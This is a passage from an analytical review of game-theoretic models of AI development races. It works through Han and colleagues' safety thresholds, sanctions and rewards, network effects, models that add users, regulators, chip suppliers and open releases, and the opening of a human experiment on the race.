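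Han and colleagues measure payoffs as averages per round. Suppose the prize is so large that *b* and *c* hardly matter. Two safe developers each earn *B*/2*W*. Two unsafe ones finish in *W*/*s* rounds, so each earns (1 − *p*)*sB*/2*W*. An unsafe developer with a safe rival takes the whole prize and earns (1 − *p*)*sB*/*W*, while the rival earns almost nothing.

With *s* = 1.5, *W* = 100 and *B* = 10,000, the payoffs per round are as follows.

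| Disaster risk | Both safe | Safe, rival unsafe | Unsafe, rival safe | Both unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50 | 0 | 120 | 60 |
| 50% | 50 | 0 | 75 | 37.5 |
| 70% | 50 | 0 | 45 | 22.5 |
| 90% | 50 | 0 | 15 | 7.5 |

Three comparisons divide up the range of risks.

- Two safe developers do better than two unsafe ones if 1 > (1 − *p*)*s*, so *p* must exceed 1 − 1/*s*, or 0.33.
- Mutual safety is a Nash equilibrium if a developer with a safe rival does better by staying safe. This requires 1 > 2(1 − *p*)*s*, so *p* must exceed 1 − 1/(2*s*), or 0.67.
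- Safety is risk-dominant if it does better against a rival equally likely to be safe or unsafe. Adding up each strategy's two payoffs gives 1 > 3(1 − *p*)*s*, so *p* must exceed 1 − 1/(3*s*), or 0.78.

Han and colleagues report the thresholds of 0.33 and 0.78, and they call the range between them the dilemma zone, because developers would do better if all were safe but imitation makes them unsafe. The same payoffs give a third threshold of 0.67 within this zone. Up to 0.67 the race is a prisoner's dilemma and imitation selects its only equilibrium, while above 0.67 the race is a stag hunt.

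### Choosing between two equilibria

When the risk is 70 percent, a developer with a safe rival earns 50 by being safe and 45 by being unsafe. Mutual safety is therefore an equilibrium, and each developer earns more than twice as much there as in the other equilibrium, where both are unsafe. The Nash concept does not determine which of the two to expect.

In a population with a share *x* of safe developers, safe developers earn 50*x* and unsafe ones earn 45*x* + 22.5(1 − *x*). Safe developers earn more only if they make up more than about 82 percent of the population. In a safe population of 100, imitation starts to spread unsafe development after about 18 developers switch, while in an unsafe population more than 80 must switch before imitation starts to spread safe development. With β = 0.1, Han and colleagues' formula for the chance of a takeover implies that one unsafe developer takes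 over a safe population about once in 700 attempts, while one safe developer takes over an unsafe population less than once in 10<sup>40</sup> attempts. In the long run the population is almost always unsafe. At a risk of 78 percent the tipping point is one half, and at higher risks the long-run outcome is safety.

*Both eyes open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) uses this general rule for such races: where both outcomes are equilibria, social learning selects the risk-dominant one. Reaching the long-run distribution may take a long time, though. In a population of 100, an unsafe newcomer that takes over once in 700 attempts does worse than a strategy that spreads by pure luck, which would take over once in 100. An industry that started out safe at this level of risk could stay safe through hundreds of experiments with cutting corners. For a race that happens only once, the starting point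 may matter more than the long-run distribution.

Han and colleagues also include a conditional strategy that plays safe in the first round and then copies its rival's previous move. Although this kind of retaliation supports cooperation in many repeated games, it leaves the thresholds unchanged here because the unsafe developer gains a lead in the first round that its rival never closes, and any lead at the finish wins the whole prize. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a small lead brings only a small gain in profit, which helps explain why matching a rival's speed deters racing in that model but not in Han and colleagues' model.

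### What the thresholds depend on

Averaging payoffs over rounds treats a developer that finishes 1.5 times as fast as earning 1.5 times as much, as if an equally valuable race began as soon as the last one ended. If developers cared about their total winnings from one race, two safe developers would do better than two unsafe ones at any level of risk. Mutual safety would be an equilibrium above 50 percent risk, and imitation would favour it above 67 percent. The region below 33 percent, which Han and colleagues call an innovation zone where regulation would do harm, exists only because of the averaging. The comparison also counts only the developers' payoffs, so the harm a disaster does to the public does not count against being unsafe.

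The main version of the model treats disaster as a private risk. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) defends this choice by arguing that many of the most severe risks of advanced AI may fall first on its developers and immediate users. If so, a safe developer should benefit when a disaster eliminates its unsafe rival, but in the model it still gets no part of the prize. If it instead went on to finish the race and win, at a disaster risk of 70 percent it would earn 70 per round against an unsafe rival, compared with 22.5 for being unsafe too, and safety would be the best reply to both safe and unsafe rivals.

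Han and colleagues also modeled a shared risk, in which the disaster destroys some or all of the safe rival's payoff too. The thresholds in the race for a large prize did not change. This is weaker evidence of robustness than it seems, because a safe developer that loses the race has almost no payoff to lose. Developers with valuable existing businesses, like those in Gan's model, would have much more to lose.

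### More than two developers

The version for *N* developers keeps the same rules. Suppose *k* of them are always safe and the rest are always unsafe. Leaving out monitoring, each safe developer's average payoff per round is

*b* / (*k* + *s*(*N* − *k*)) − *c*,

plus a share of the prize, *B*/(*NW*), if all *N* are safe. Each unsafe developer's average payoff is

(1 − *p*) × [*sB* / (*W*(*N* − *k*)) + *sb* / (*k* + *s*(*N* − *k*))].

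When the prize dwarfs other income, the point at which developers are better off all safe than all unsafe stays at 1 − 1/*s*. Universal safety becomes a Nash equilibrium above 1 − 1/(*Ns*). Imitation favours safety only above

1 − 1/(*s* × *N* × *H<sub>N</sub>*),

where *H<sub>N</sub>* is the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*N*. This sum appears because the test for risk dominance gives equal weight to every possible number of unsafe rivals, and the unsafe developers split the prize between them. For *s* = 1.5, the thresholds are as follows.

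| Developers in each race | All safe beats all unsafe | Universal safety is an equilibrium | Imitation favours safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33% | 67% | 78% |
| 3 | 33% | 78% | 88% |
| 5 | 33% | 87% | 94% |
| 10 | 33% | 93% | 98% |

Larger races are worse because one unsafe developer can take the whole prize. When the others are careful, a developer that abandons safety goes from a one-in-*N* share of the prize to all of it. The incentive to abandon safety therefore grows with the number of developers, unlike in Polborn's model.

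### When the prize is very far away

If the race takes a million rounds, the prize adds only 0.01 per round in the example, and developers care about current income. Han and colleagues set *b* at 4 and *c* at 1. Monitoring now matters, because an unsafe developer that is found out earns nothing from the market in that round. (In the short race monitoring hardly matters, since a developer that is found out can still win the prize.)

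If monitoring catches unsafe developers half the time, safe development spreads whatever the risk of disaster. But when that risk is below 33 percent, two unsafe developers would earn more than two safe ones. Han and colleagues conclude that regulators should encourage risk-taking in such cases, which again takes only the developers' payoffs into account.

Part of their argument for it also depends on an inconsistency. Without monitoring, mutual safety has the higher payoff when the risk of disaster is above 50 percent, but they find that the conditional strategy can displace unsafe development from 25 percent upwards, which looks like too much caution. Against an unsafe rival, the conditional developer is also unsafe from the second round on, but their payoff table does not lower its payoff for the resulting risk of disaster. When that risk is included, both thresholds are 50 percent and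 the excess caution disappears.

### Rewards and sanctions between developers

*Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) models safe developers that can change a rival's speed. A punishing developer always acts safely and gives up some of its own speed to slow down a rival that has acted unsafely. It might do this by reporting misconduct to the authorities or refusing to collaborate. A rewarding developer gives up some of its own speed to help a safe rival go faster, for instance by sharing knowledge or staff.

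The harshest sanction stops both the punisher and the unsafe developer, so the two earn almost nothing when they meet. Which strategy is favoured then depends on how each does against its own kind. Punishers earn 50 together and unsafe developers earn (1 − *p*) × 75, so punishers are favoured whenever the risk *p* is above 33 percent. The dilemma zone disappears, even though the sanction slows the punisher as much as its target.

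Milder sanctions achieve less. If both developers lose the same amount of speed and the race then lasts *r* rounds, a punisher is favoured over an unsafe developer above

1 − 1/(*s* + 2*W*/*r*).

(The paper prints 2*Wr*, but the inequality before it requires 2*W*/*r*.) If a sanction cuts the unsafe developer's speed from 1.5 to 0.75 and the punisher's from 1 to 0.25, the race lasts about 132 rounds instead of 67, and the threshold falls from 78 to 67 percent. The unsafe developer still wins, so this sanction works only because payoffs are averages per round. It would not deter a developer that cared about winning and did not mind waiting.

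Punishers also have trouble maintaining their numbers. When no developer is unsafe, punishers behave exactly like ordinary safe developers, so the population can drift from punishing to merely being safe. Unsafe development can then return in the dilemma zone. If a sanction sets the punisher back only slightly but its target severely, the punisher may overtake the target and win the race. Punishers can then spread even at low risks where unsafe development would leave everyone better off, which Han and colleagues call over-regulation.

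Rewards don't cause that problem, but they must speed up the receiver more than they slow the giver. In one of the paper's examples, a reward slows the giver by 1.5 steps per round and speeds up the receiver by 3. Two developers who reward each other therefore each advance 2.5 steps per round, which is faster than an unsafe developer and avoids the danger. Their strategy is favoured over unsafe development when the risk exceeds 44 percent. However, a safe developer that accepts rewards without giving any does even better. Such developers displace the rewarders, unsafe developers then displace the non-rewarders, and the cycle starts again. Rewarders are rare at any given time, but they repeatedly bring the population back to safe development.

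Han and colleagues find that punishment usually reduces unsafe behaviour more than rewards do, except when rewards require a large sacrifice from the giver and bring the receiver a much larger benefit. They recommend rewards when nobody knows how risky the technology is, and sanctions when the risk is clearly high. The case for rewards is stronger than the model suggests in one respect, because knowledge is easy to share and a safety technique could plausibly save the receiver far more time than the giver spends sharing it. The case against sanctions depends heavily on the innovation zone, and therefore on whether the payoff averaging that produces that zone is sound.

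### Unequal networks of developers

In the models described so far, every developer is equally likely to meet every other. Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020) instead placed developers on networks in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, where each competes with and copies only its neighbours. The results barely changed on a square grid, where all developers have the same number of neighbours. They changed a great deal on scale-free networks, where most developers have a few links and a small number, called hubs, have very many. In short races on these networks, unsafe development became less common for almost all combinations of speed and risk, especially when a developer's neighbours also tended to compete with each other.

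This is probably because a hub's neighbours copy it, which changes the hub's own payoff. For example, if the disaster risk is 50 percent, an unsafe hub with 20 safe neighbours earns 75 from each of its 20 races, or 1,500 in all, compared with 1,000 if it is safe. But the neighbours then copy its success and become unsafe too, which reduces the hub's payoff to 750. A safe hub still earns 1,000 when its neighbours copy it.

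Cimpeanu and colleagues then made some developers permanently safe, beginning with the best connected, or hubs. In the short race, this led many other developers to choose safety. In the very long race, making only the largest hub in a population of 1,000 permanently safe was usually enough to make everyone safe, even when unsafe development would have had a higher payoff. In a population without hubs, making 10 percent of developers permanently safe had very little effect. These results suggest that regulators could concentrate on a few influential companies.

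The suggestion depends on how developers judge success when they copy each other. Payoffs in the main simulations are totals over all of a developer's races, so a hub looks successful partly because it is in so many of them. When Cimpeanu and colleagues divided each payoff by the number of links, almost all of the improvement vanished. The main simulations fit a small company that copies a giant's safety practices because the giant is rich. If the company instead asks how much those practices earn per product, the version with divided payoffs fits better. Hubs also won't necessarily be safe, since in the very long race they preferred unsafe development whether or not it was better for the group.

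### Is a handful of companies an imitating population?

Only a few companies build frontier AI systems, but the simulations involve 100 developers, or about 1,000 on the larger networks. Bova, Di Stefano and Han model 50 companies, though they acknowledge that barriers to entry may keep the number small in especially lucrative and risky fields.

The result changes when there are only a few developers, because imitation depends on how a developer's payoff compares with its rivals', while a best reply depends only on its own payoff. Suppose five safe developers race each other in pairs at a risk of 70 percent, and one turns unsafe. Its payoff falls from 50 to 45, so a developer that calculated its best reply would have stayed safe. But each of the other four now loses one of its four races, and its payoff falls to 37.5. The unsafe developer now has the highest payoff, so the others start to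 copy it. The risk above which imitation favours safety is about 85 percent with five developers, compared with 78 percent in a large population. If all five compete in a single race, an unsafe developer does better than its safe rivals at any risk below 100 percent. Safety can spread in the model only if developers can see other races in which everyone was safe and did well.

One reply is that developers have many races to learn from. The Conversation's *AI developers often ignore safety in the pursuit of a breakthrough* describes hundreds of AI races with different goals, from digital marketing to military hardware, entered by companies, research centres and countries. A large population of imitators is a reasonable model for products like these. Developers of marketing software, for example, can see which competitors cut corners and what happened to them. The reply is much weaker for the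 race to build the most capable system, which has few entrants and may finish only once.

A further objection is that large companies employ people to look ahead and don't simply copy whoever is winning. The modellers can answer that the copying rule is only meant to approximate how people learn. Cimpeanu and colleagues chose their value of β to match laboratory experiments on human decisions, and *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* uses the same rule to predict how often people act unsafely in a game built on this race. A company's board may not behave like a participant in an experiment, but for much of the range of risk this makes no difference. Below a risk of 67 percent in the two-developer example, being unsafe is the best reply whatever the rival does, so developers that calculate and developers that imitate both end up unsafe. Above 67 percent,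 a calculating developer that thought its rival equally likely to be safe or unsafe would apply the same test of risk dominance and reach the same threshold of 78 percent.

The assumption about what imitators can see is harder to defend. In the model, developers compare average payoffs that already include the chance of disaster, but real companies see only what has happened so far. At a 90 percent risk of disaster, for example, an unsafe developer with a safe rival earns 150 if nothing goes wrong and nothing if disaster strikes, for an average of 15. If failures are frequent and harm only the developer responsible, imitators will see many of them and learn to be careful. But if the disaster has never happened, they will see only the successes, and copying will spread unsafe development at any level of risk. A shared disaster might also leave nobody to learn from it. The model therefore probably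 understates the danger of imitation when the risks are gravest.

Imitation also leaves out what developers believe. *To Regulate or Not*, the journal version of Han and colleagues' paper, opens with the idea that belief in an AI race can make the race real, even if it was not real before. In the model, however, developers respond only to payoffs and have no expectations for such a belief to change. Developers in a stag hunt who reason about each other would have such expectations.

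## Adding users, regulators, suppliers and open models

A developer-only model treats the behavior of customers, regulators and chip makers as fixed numbers in the developers' payoffs, and changing those numbers can change which game the developers are playing. In the two-developer payoff tables, for instance, a lone cutter's payoff falls from 4 to 2 if customers desert it, which turns a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. Suppose that a share *q* of customers check how careful each developer is and desert a careless one, so that a lone cutter gets 4 − 2*q*. If fewer than half check, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If three-quarters check, it is a stag hunt in which a developer should be careful only if it is at least two-thirds confident that its rival will be.

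But checking takes time and money, so *q* depends on customers' choices. Similarly, the penalty for unsafe development depends on a regulator's willingness to enforce it, and the price of computing power depends on suppliers. These dependencies are the main argument for ecosystem models that add other actors, though they don't show that any particular model describes those actors well.

### Businesses that buy access to a model

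Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, studies a developer, called the provider, that sells access to its AI model to several competing firms. They might be travel agencies that use a chatbot to deal with customers. If the chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers. The provider and the agencies can both make such accidents rarer by collecting more data for safety training. They move in this order:

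1. The provider decides how much safety data to collect.
2. The provider and each firm agree on a fee. Each pair divides the gain from its deal according to bargaining power, taking the other fees as given.
3. Each firm decides how much safety data of its own to add.
4. The firms choose how much to produce, and prices adjust until customers buy it all.

Everyone sees the earlier moves. Tsoy works backwards from the last stage, where the firms' production choices form a Nash equilibrium. A firm's cost per unit is

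*a* + *b* / (*k* + *n*<sup>ρ</sup>)<sup>β</sup>,

where *k* is the firm's own safety data and *n* is the provider's. The exponent ρ is below 1 because the provider's data is less relevant to any one firm's work. The cost of accidents is the second term, which shrinks as data accumulates.

A firm with fewer accidents has lower costs, so it can sell more, partly by taking sales from its rivals. Suppose five firms sell moderately close substitutes (0.5 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1). For every 3.5 that a firm gains by lowering its costs slightly, its four rivals lose 2 between them, so the industry gains only 1.5. Each firm considers its own gain of 3.5 and ignores its rivals' loss. If doubling the safety data halves the cost of accidents, the firms therefore aim for 53 percent more data than would maximise the industry's profit.

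Customers also gain from lower costs, and when Tsoy counts that gain, the firms in this example fall about 3 percent short of the best level of safety. They exceed it only when there are many firms or their products are very similar. Competition can also lower safety, because each firm sells less when there are more firms and so has less to gain from lower costs. Going from two firms to five lowers the level of safety each firm aims for by about 17 percent.

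The provider has a different problem, because it can charge the firms for only part of the money its safety work saves them. With equal bargaining power and a flat subscription fee, it keeps half the saving. If ρ is also one half, it collects about a quarter of the safety data that would maximise the industry's profit. The firms would together be willing to pay for more, but each negotiates its own fee after the provider has invested.

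If the firms do some safety work themselves, they make up the shortfall, so the final products are just as safe but cost more to make. The shortfall affects safety only when the provider does all the safety work. Even then, the provider may not underinvest by the industry's standard, because a firm without the model would lose sales to rivals that had it and so will pay more for it. In the five-firm example, this more than offsets the effect of the provider's half share.

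In Tsoy's model, a minimum safety standard for the provider or the firms never lowers the safety of the final products, though a very strict one could drive the provider out of the market or lead firms to stop using AI. Moving existing liability from the firms to the provider changes only the fees, because the provider passes the cost on.

The model covers everyday failures such as toxic output and bad advice, and Tsoy explicitly excludes catastrophic risk. The exclusion matters because each firm invests to avoid a risk that only it bears. A travel agency gains an advantage over its rivals by preventing its own chatbot's mistakes, but not by preventing a disaster that would ruin them all.

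There is also only one provider, so developers don't race each other. Tsoy sketches a version with several providers and concludes that competition would lower their fees without changing how much they invest in safety. But in that version, providers and firms pair up before the providers invest, so a provider can't attract customers by building a safer model, which is the most obvious way competition might improve safety.

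### When a weak rule makes products less safe

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) presents a model in which weak minimum safety standards can backfire. The model also has a developer that builds a general-purpose system and a specialist that adapts it for a particular use. First, a regulator announces minimum safety levels. The two companies then agree on how to split the revenue, the developer invests in safety, and the specialist adds to that investment. Each player sees the earlier moves before making its own, and the solution is a subgame-perfect equilibrium.

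In the simplest example, revenue equals the product's final level of safety, and each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds. If the companies split the revenue equally and there is no regulation, each adds 0.25, the product's safety level is 0.5, and each makes a profit of about 0.19.

Suppose the regulator requires the specialist to deliver at least 0.49, slightly less than the market already provides. The developer can then stop investing, because the specialist still does better by meeting the standard alone than by giving up. The developer's profit rises to 0.245, the specialist's falls to 0.005, and the product's safety falls to 0.49. With the revenue split held at one half, any standard between 0.375 and 0.5 has this effect, and the lowest of these reduce safety by almost a quarter. A standard above 0.5 cannot reduce safety in this way.

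Laufer and colleagues prove that, for any revenue split that gives both companies a share, some weak standard for the specialist will backfire. They also find that setting standards for both companies can make both better off. If the developer must reach 0.5 and the specialist must reach 1, each earns 0.25 and the product is twice as safe as before. Companies therefore have a reason to ask for binding rules, because they couldn't achieve this by a simple promise. Once the developer had invested 0.5, the specialist would do best to stop at 0.75, and the developer would earn less than it does without regulation.

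Tsoy finds no backfiring, and attributes the difference to Laufer and colleagues' simpler treatment of costs, competition and bargaining. The bargaining seems to matter most. In Laufer and colleagues' model, the companies fix their shares of revenue before anyone invests. If a standard guarantees the final level of safety, further work by the developer only saves the specialist money, and the developer gets none of that saving. In Tsoy's model, the companies set the fee after the provider has invested, so a provider that saves its customers work can charge them more.

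Changing only this part of Laufer and colleagues' example removes the problem, without adding competition among specialists or changing the cost formula. Suppose the companies agree on a flat fee after the developer has invested, and the fee splits the remaining gain equally. Without regulation, the developer contributes 0.25 and the product reaches 0.75. A standard of 0.74 for the specialist then changes nothing, while a standard of 0.9 leads the developer to raise its contribution to 0.3. A business that can test a finished model before paying for it is closer to Tsoy's assumption, while a partnership that agrees on revenue shares in advance is closer to Laufer and colleagues'.

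### Regulators who need a reason to enforce the rules

The models so far treat regulation as a rule that everyone obeys. *Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi, Bova and colleagues, 2024) instead gives regulators payoffs of their own. This makes most sense for private auditors or other bodies that enforce rules on a government's behalf, since they may want to save money.

As in *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?*, users choose whether to adopt an AI system, developers whether to comply and regulators whether to enforce. Each interaction involves one user, one developer and one regulator, who all choose simultaneously. In the basic version, nobody knows what the others will do, and players imitate others in their own population.

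A developer saves *c* by breaking the rules but pays a fine *u* if the user adopts the system and the regulator enforces. If a share *x* of users adopt and a share *z* of regulators enforce, compliance pays only when

*uxz* > *c*.

Regulators receive funding whenever a user adopts the system, whether or not they enforce the rules. Enforcement costs money and brings them nothing, so they always do better without it. Developers then have no reason to comply, however large the fine. Users adopt the unsafe systems if they are still worth having, and otherwise don't adopt them.

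Alalawi and colleagues consider two remedies. One is to reward regulators for catching unsafe developers. This helps, but it cannot produce a stable state in which everyone complies, because regulators would then have nobody to catch and would stop enforcing. Suppose that compliance costs a developer 1 and the fine is 4, while enforcement costs a regulator 1 and catching an unsafe developer brings it 5 after expenses. If all users adopt, the payoffs balance when 25 percent of regulators enforce and 20 percent of developers are unsafe. In a very large population without mutation, imitation would make the shares circle this point without settling there. Doubling the fine would halve the share of regulators that enforce at the balance point, but 20 percent of developers would still be unsafe, because that share depends only on the regulators' costs and rewards.

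The other remedy is to publish regulators' records, so that users can adopt AI only where the regulator has a good reputation. A lax regulator then loses its funding. If funding is worth 4 and enforcement costs 1, regulators gain by enforcing when all developers comply and more than a quarter of users follow this rule. Users can then settle on adopting, developers on complying and regulators on enforcing. However, the bad outcome remains possible. If few users check the records, regulators don't gain by enforcing, so none builds a good record for users to find.

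Both remedies depend on where regulators get their money. A regulator with a fixed government budget would not lose funding when users stayed away, so their caution would have no effect on it.

### Users who trust and users who check

Users in Alalawi and colleagues' model learn about regulators but never check the AI system itself. In *Trust or Check?*, users deal with the same developer repeatedly and can check whether its system is safe, though checking lowers their payoff. Trust means checking less often. Some users always adopt the system without checking, and some never adopt it. Others check every round and stop using a system that proves unsafe. Another group starts by checking every round but checks only occasionally after a run of good results. The last group checks only occasionally after a run of bad results, in case the system has improved. Developers are either safe or unsafe,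 and an unsafe one is penalised in each round in which a user adopts its system. The regulator makes no choices in this model.

Users who check can lead developers to choose safety even without a penalty. Suppose an interaction lasts ten rounds, each adoption brings the developer 4, and safety costs it 1 per round. A safe developer earns 3 per round. An unsafe one earns 4 per round from users who trust it blindly, but averages 0.4 per round from users who check, because they leave after the first round. Safe development therefore earns more if at least 28 percent of users check and the rest trust blindly. With a penalty of 0.5, the share needed falls to 16 percent, and with a penalty above 1, safe development earns more even if nobody checks.

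Users have a reason to leave the checking to others. When every developer is safe, checking lowers a user's payoff and changes nothing. If each check lowers it by 0.5, a user who checks every round gets 0.5 less per round than one who trusts blindly. A user who checks for three rounds and then checks one time in ten gets only about 0.19 less per round. That is still a loss, so blind trust can spread until developers again do better by being unsafe.

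The paper analyses the model with imitation in finite populations, imitation in infinite populations, and reinforcement learning, in which players learn from their own trial and error. All three methods lead to the same possible long-run outcomes: users avoid AI while developers make unsafe systems, users widely adopt unsafe systems, or users widely adopt safe ones. Wide adoption of safe systems requires a penalty larger than the cost of safety, and a low enough cost of checking that users check at least occasionally.

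A large penalty alone does not make safety profitable, because developers pay it only when someone adopts their systems. If nobody does, neither safe nor unsafe developers sell anything, and the safe ones do worse because they have spent money on safety. Safety can be profitable only if some users are willing to try a system and check it.

The paper recommends making AI systems more transparent so that they are easier to check. This is sensible advice for problems that users can see, such as unreliable answers, but much less useful for a shared hazard. Users can't easily find out whether a developer might lose control of its unreleased systems, and refusing to use those systems would not protect users.

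The penalty also raises the question of why a regulator would impose it, which Alalawi and colleagues' model tries to answer. In both models, developers copy one another but do not race for a prize, so a developer's payoff from a given meeting does not depend on whether another developer is safer or faster.

### The price of computing power

*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) adds a supplier of computing power to the race between developers. The supplier sets its prices first. Each developer then decides how much computing power to buy and how to divide it between performance and safety, without seeing its rivals' choices. A developer's chance of winning equals its share of total performance. In the main version, any developer can cause a disaster, which harms them all.

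Performance is *p* = *BX<sub>p</sub>*<sup>β</sup>, where *X<sub>p</sub>* is the computing power spent on it. A developer's odds of not causing a disaster are

*s* = *AX<sub>s</sub>*<sup>α</sup>*p*<sup>−θ</sup>,

where *X<sub>s</sub>* is the computing power spent on safety. If θ is positive, a more capable system is harder to make safe. In the basic version, developers know all of these values and one another's payoffs. Jensen and colleagues find the Nash equilibrium by computer, repeatedly replacing each developer's choice with its best reply until the choices stop changing.

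When developers are identical, more expensive computing power makes the race safer if and only if θ is greater than α/β. Suppose α and β are both 0.5 and a developer doubles its spending on both performance and safety. If θ is 1.5, its odds of avoiding a disaster fall by 16 percent, because the extra performance adds more danger than the extra safety work removes. If θ is 0.5, the odds rise by 19 percent. More expensive computing power has the opposite effect, so it makes the race safer when θ is 1.5 and more dangerous when θ is 0.5.

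Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also found that extra resources can raise or lower the risk. The direction depends on the number of developers in their model and on the technology in Jensen and colleagues' model. A government that wanted to make AI safer by restricting chips would need to know about both, but there is little evidence about θ. Jensen and colleagues cite a finding that helpful and harmless language models improve similarly as they grow, but a chatbot's harmlessness may be weak evidence about the risk of disaster.

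A supplier can also charge developers different prices. A small discount for one developer may make the race more dangerous, while a very large one makes disaster very unlikely. With a large enough discount, the favoured developer no longer has to worry about its rivals and can spend freely on safety. This result assumes the prize has a fixed size. A developer that valued extra performance for its own sake might spend the discount on performance instead of safety.

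If two developers differ in how costly they think a disaster would be, it is often safer to give the discount to the less worried one. Giving it to the more worried developer puts its rival under pressure to cut corners, and the rival responds strongly. The less worried developer is under less pressure if it gets the discount itself, and the more worried one still takes care. Jensen and colleagues find the opposite in some cases where developers disagree about how hard safety is. If only the winner can cause a disaster and one developer thinks safety is trivially easy, its rival should get the discount.

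These claims were tested at many combinations of values but not proved. A more serious limitation is that the supplier has no payoff of its own. It represents someone who wants to reduce risk and can control prices, such as a government that offers subsidies. A chip maker or cloud company would usually set prices to make money, and the model does not predict what those prices would be.

### Whether to release a model openly

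Developers can also supply one another by releasing their models for anyone to use. *Why Open Source?* (Mladenovic, Courville and Gidel, 2026) models a game in which each developer chooses whether to release its model openly or keep it closed. All choose at the same time, knowing everyone's position in the race and how much each release would help each developer. A developer that opens its model gains δ from outside contributors and a better reputation, but its rivals also learn from the model. Each developer's payoff is its own final position minus that of its best-placed rival.

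A developer therefore opens its model only if δ is at least as large as the improvement this causes in the best rival's position. With two developers, this comparison doesn't depend on what the other does, but with three or more it can, because the others' choices affect which rival is best.

Suppose the leader is at 100, the second developer at 95, and a laggard at 70, and each would gain 3 by opening its own model. If the leader opened its model, the second developer would gain 6, so the leader stays closed. If the second developer opened its model, the leader would gain 4, so the second developer stays closed too. The others could learn little from the laggard's model and would gain only 1 each, so the laggard opens it. These choices form a Nash equilibrium, and they illustrate why developers that are behind have the strongest reason to release their models.

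It also shows that Gan's proposal that every developer publish all its capability findings would be hard to achieve voluntarily, because the leader would be giving up its lead. But Mladenovic and colleagues leave safety out of the payoffs, so a leader in their model has no reason to accept a smaller lead in return for a safer race.

They also state a condition under which an equilibrium maximises the developers' total scientific progress, but every equilibrium meets that condition, whether or not it maximises the total. When releases help everyone, total progress is greatest if all developers open their models. In the example, the leader would add at least 9 to the total by releasing its model, but it would still keep the model closed.

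Everyone staying closed may be an equilibrium. The paper's main technical result is that deciding whether there is any other equilibrium without randomised choices is NP-hard, so no known method is fast for every large game of this kind, and most computer scientists think none exists.

This matters little for predicting what a few frontier developers will do. Five developers have only 32 combinations of choices, which a computer can check immediately, while fifty have more than a quadrillion. Even with fifty developers, the result concerns the hardest cases, and Mladenovic and colleagues prove it with an artificial game that represents a logic puzzle. If developers can release part of a model, an equilibrium without randomised choices always exists, although finding one may take a lot of computation.

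The result weakens the case for expecting equilibrium play in a large community of developers. If a modeller with complete information cannot find an equilibrium in a reasonable time, there is no good reason to assume that the developers will calculate one. They might keep reacting to one another instead.

With five developers, measurement is the harder problem. The model needs 30 numbers, covering each developer's position, its gain from opening its own model, and the help it would give each rival. Small errors in these numbers can change the prediction. In the example, if the leader's release would help the second developer by 2 instead of 6, the leader should open its model. Mladenovic and colleagues acknowledge this sensitivity and suggest studying developers that are unsure about these gains.

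### What the added detail costs

The RAND model, which can be either a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt, needs only four numbers, but most models with additional actors need more.

| Model | Order of moves | What players know | How the outcome is found | Numbers behind the payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tsoy | Provider, fees, firms' safety work, production | All earlier moves | Working backwards | 12 |
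| Laufer and colleagues, simplest version | Standards, revenue split, developer, specialist | All earlier moves | Working backwards | 4, plus the standards |
| Alalawi and colleagues | All at once | Nothing about the others' choices, or only the regulator's reputation | Imitation | 8, or 9 with rewards |
| *Trust or Check?* | Repeated rounds | What users learn by checking | Imitation or trial and error | 11 |
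| Jensen and colleagues, identical developers | Price, then all developers at once | All payoffs | Nash equilibrium by computer | 7 |
| Mladenovic and colleagues, five developers | All at once | All positions and gains | Nash equilibrium | 30 |

A model with a dozen adjustable parameters can fit many different histories, so a good fit is weak evidence for it. Cycles make the evidence weaker still, because a model in which regulators and developers cycle around an equilibrium is consistent with strict enforcement one year and lax enforcement a few years later. Testing such a model would require predicting when enforcement will change, but a round of imitation in these models has no defined length in months or years.

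Models with several possible outcomes are hard to test because different causes can lead to the same outcome. If users avoid AI, penalties might be too low, or they might be adequate but the industry started out with too little trust. A regulator would need to know which, since the first problem calls for higher penalties and the second for ways to help users try out and check new systems.

Simplifying assumptions can make predictions precise again, but they limit where those predictions apply. Tsoy gets exact formulas by assuming that the firms are alike and that AI lowers their costs only slightly, so no firm can use it to drive the others out. These assumptions may fit travel agencies that use chatbots, but not an industry that AI transforms.

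The number of inputs to a model matters less when a conclusion depends on only a few of them. Jensen and colleagues' rule about the price of computing power involves three of their model's seven inputs. In *Trust or Check?*, the condition that a penalty must exceed the cost of safety involves two of eleven. Such comparisons are more useful than a precise forecast that requires every input to be right.

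These conclusions can't simply be combined, because the models leave out different things. Tsoy, Laufer and colleagues, and the two models of users leave out the race for a prize. Jensen and colleagues include the race but leave out customers, and Mladenovic and colleagues leave out safety. For example, cheap checking might make developers more careful in a market without a prize but have almost no effect when the winner expects to take everything.

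The disagreement about weak standards is easier to test than most of these questions. Suppose a government sets a standard for specialists slightly below what they already achieve. In Laufer and colleagues' model, developers paid a share of revenue agreed in advance may cut their own safety work, while in Tsoy's, developers who negotiate fees afterwards will not. Researchers could compare developers' safety work under the two kinds of contract before and after the rule, without measuring how bad a catastrophe would be or how much a developer wants to win.

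## How people and language models play the race

Best replies and imitation are assumptions about behaviour that researchers can test by paying people to play a race. Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han did this in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (July 2026), using a short version of the race that Han had earlier studied as an evolutionary game.

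### The experiment

Fernández Domingos and Han recruited participants online and matched them in pairs. Their main analysis covers 338 people. Each participant played a company, and in every round both members of a pair chose at the same time between safe development, which moved their own company forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved it forward 1.5 steps. Participants also earned points in each round, and each point was worth two pence.

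| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

The race lasted at least five rounds. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last, which gave the race an expected length of nine rounds. The player who had gone further at the end won 100 points, or £2, and tied players split the prize. After each round, the players saw each other's choices, earnings and progress.

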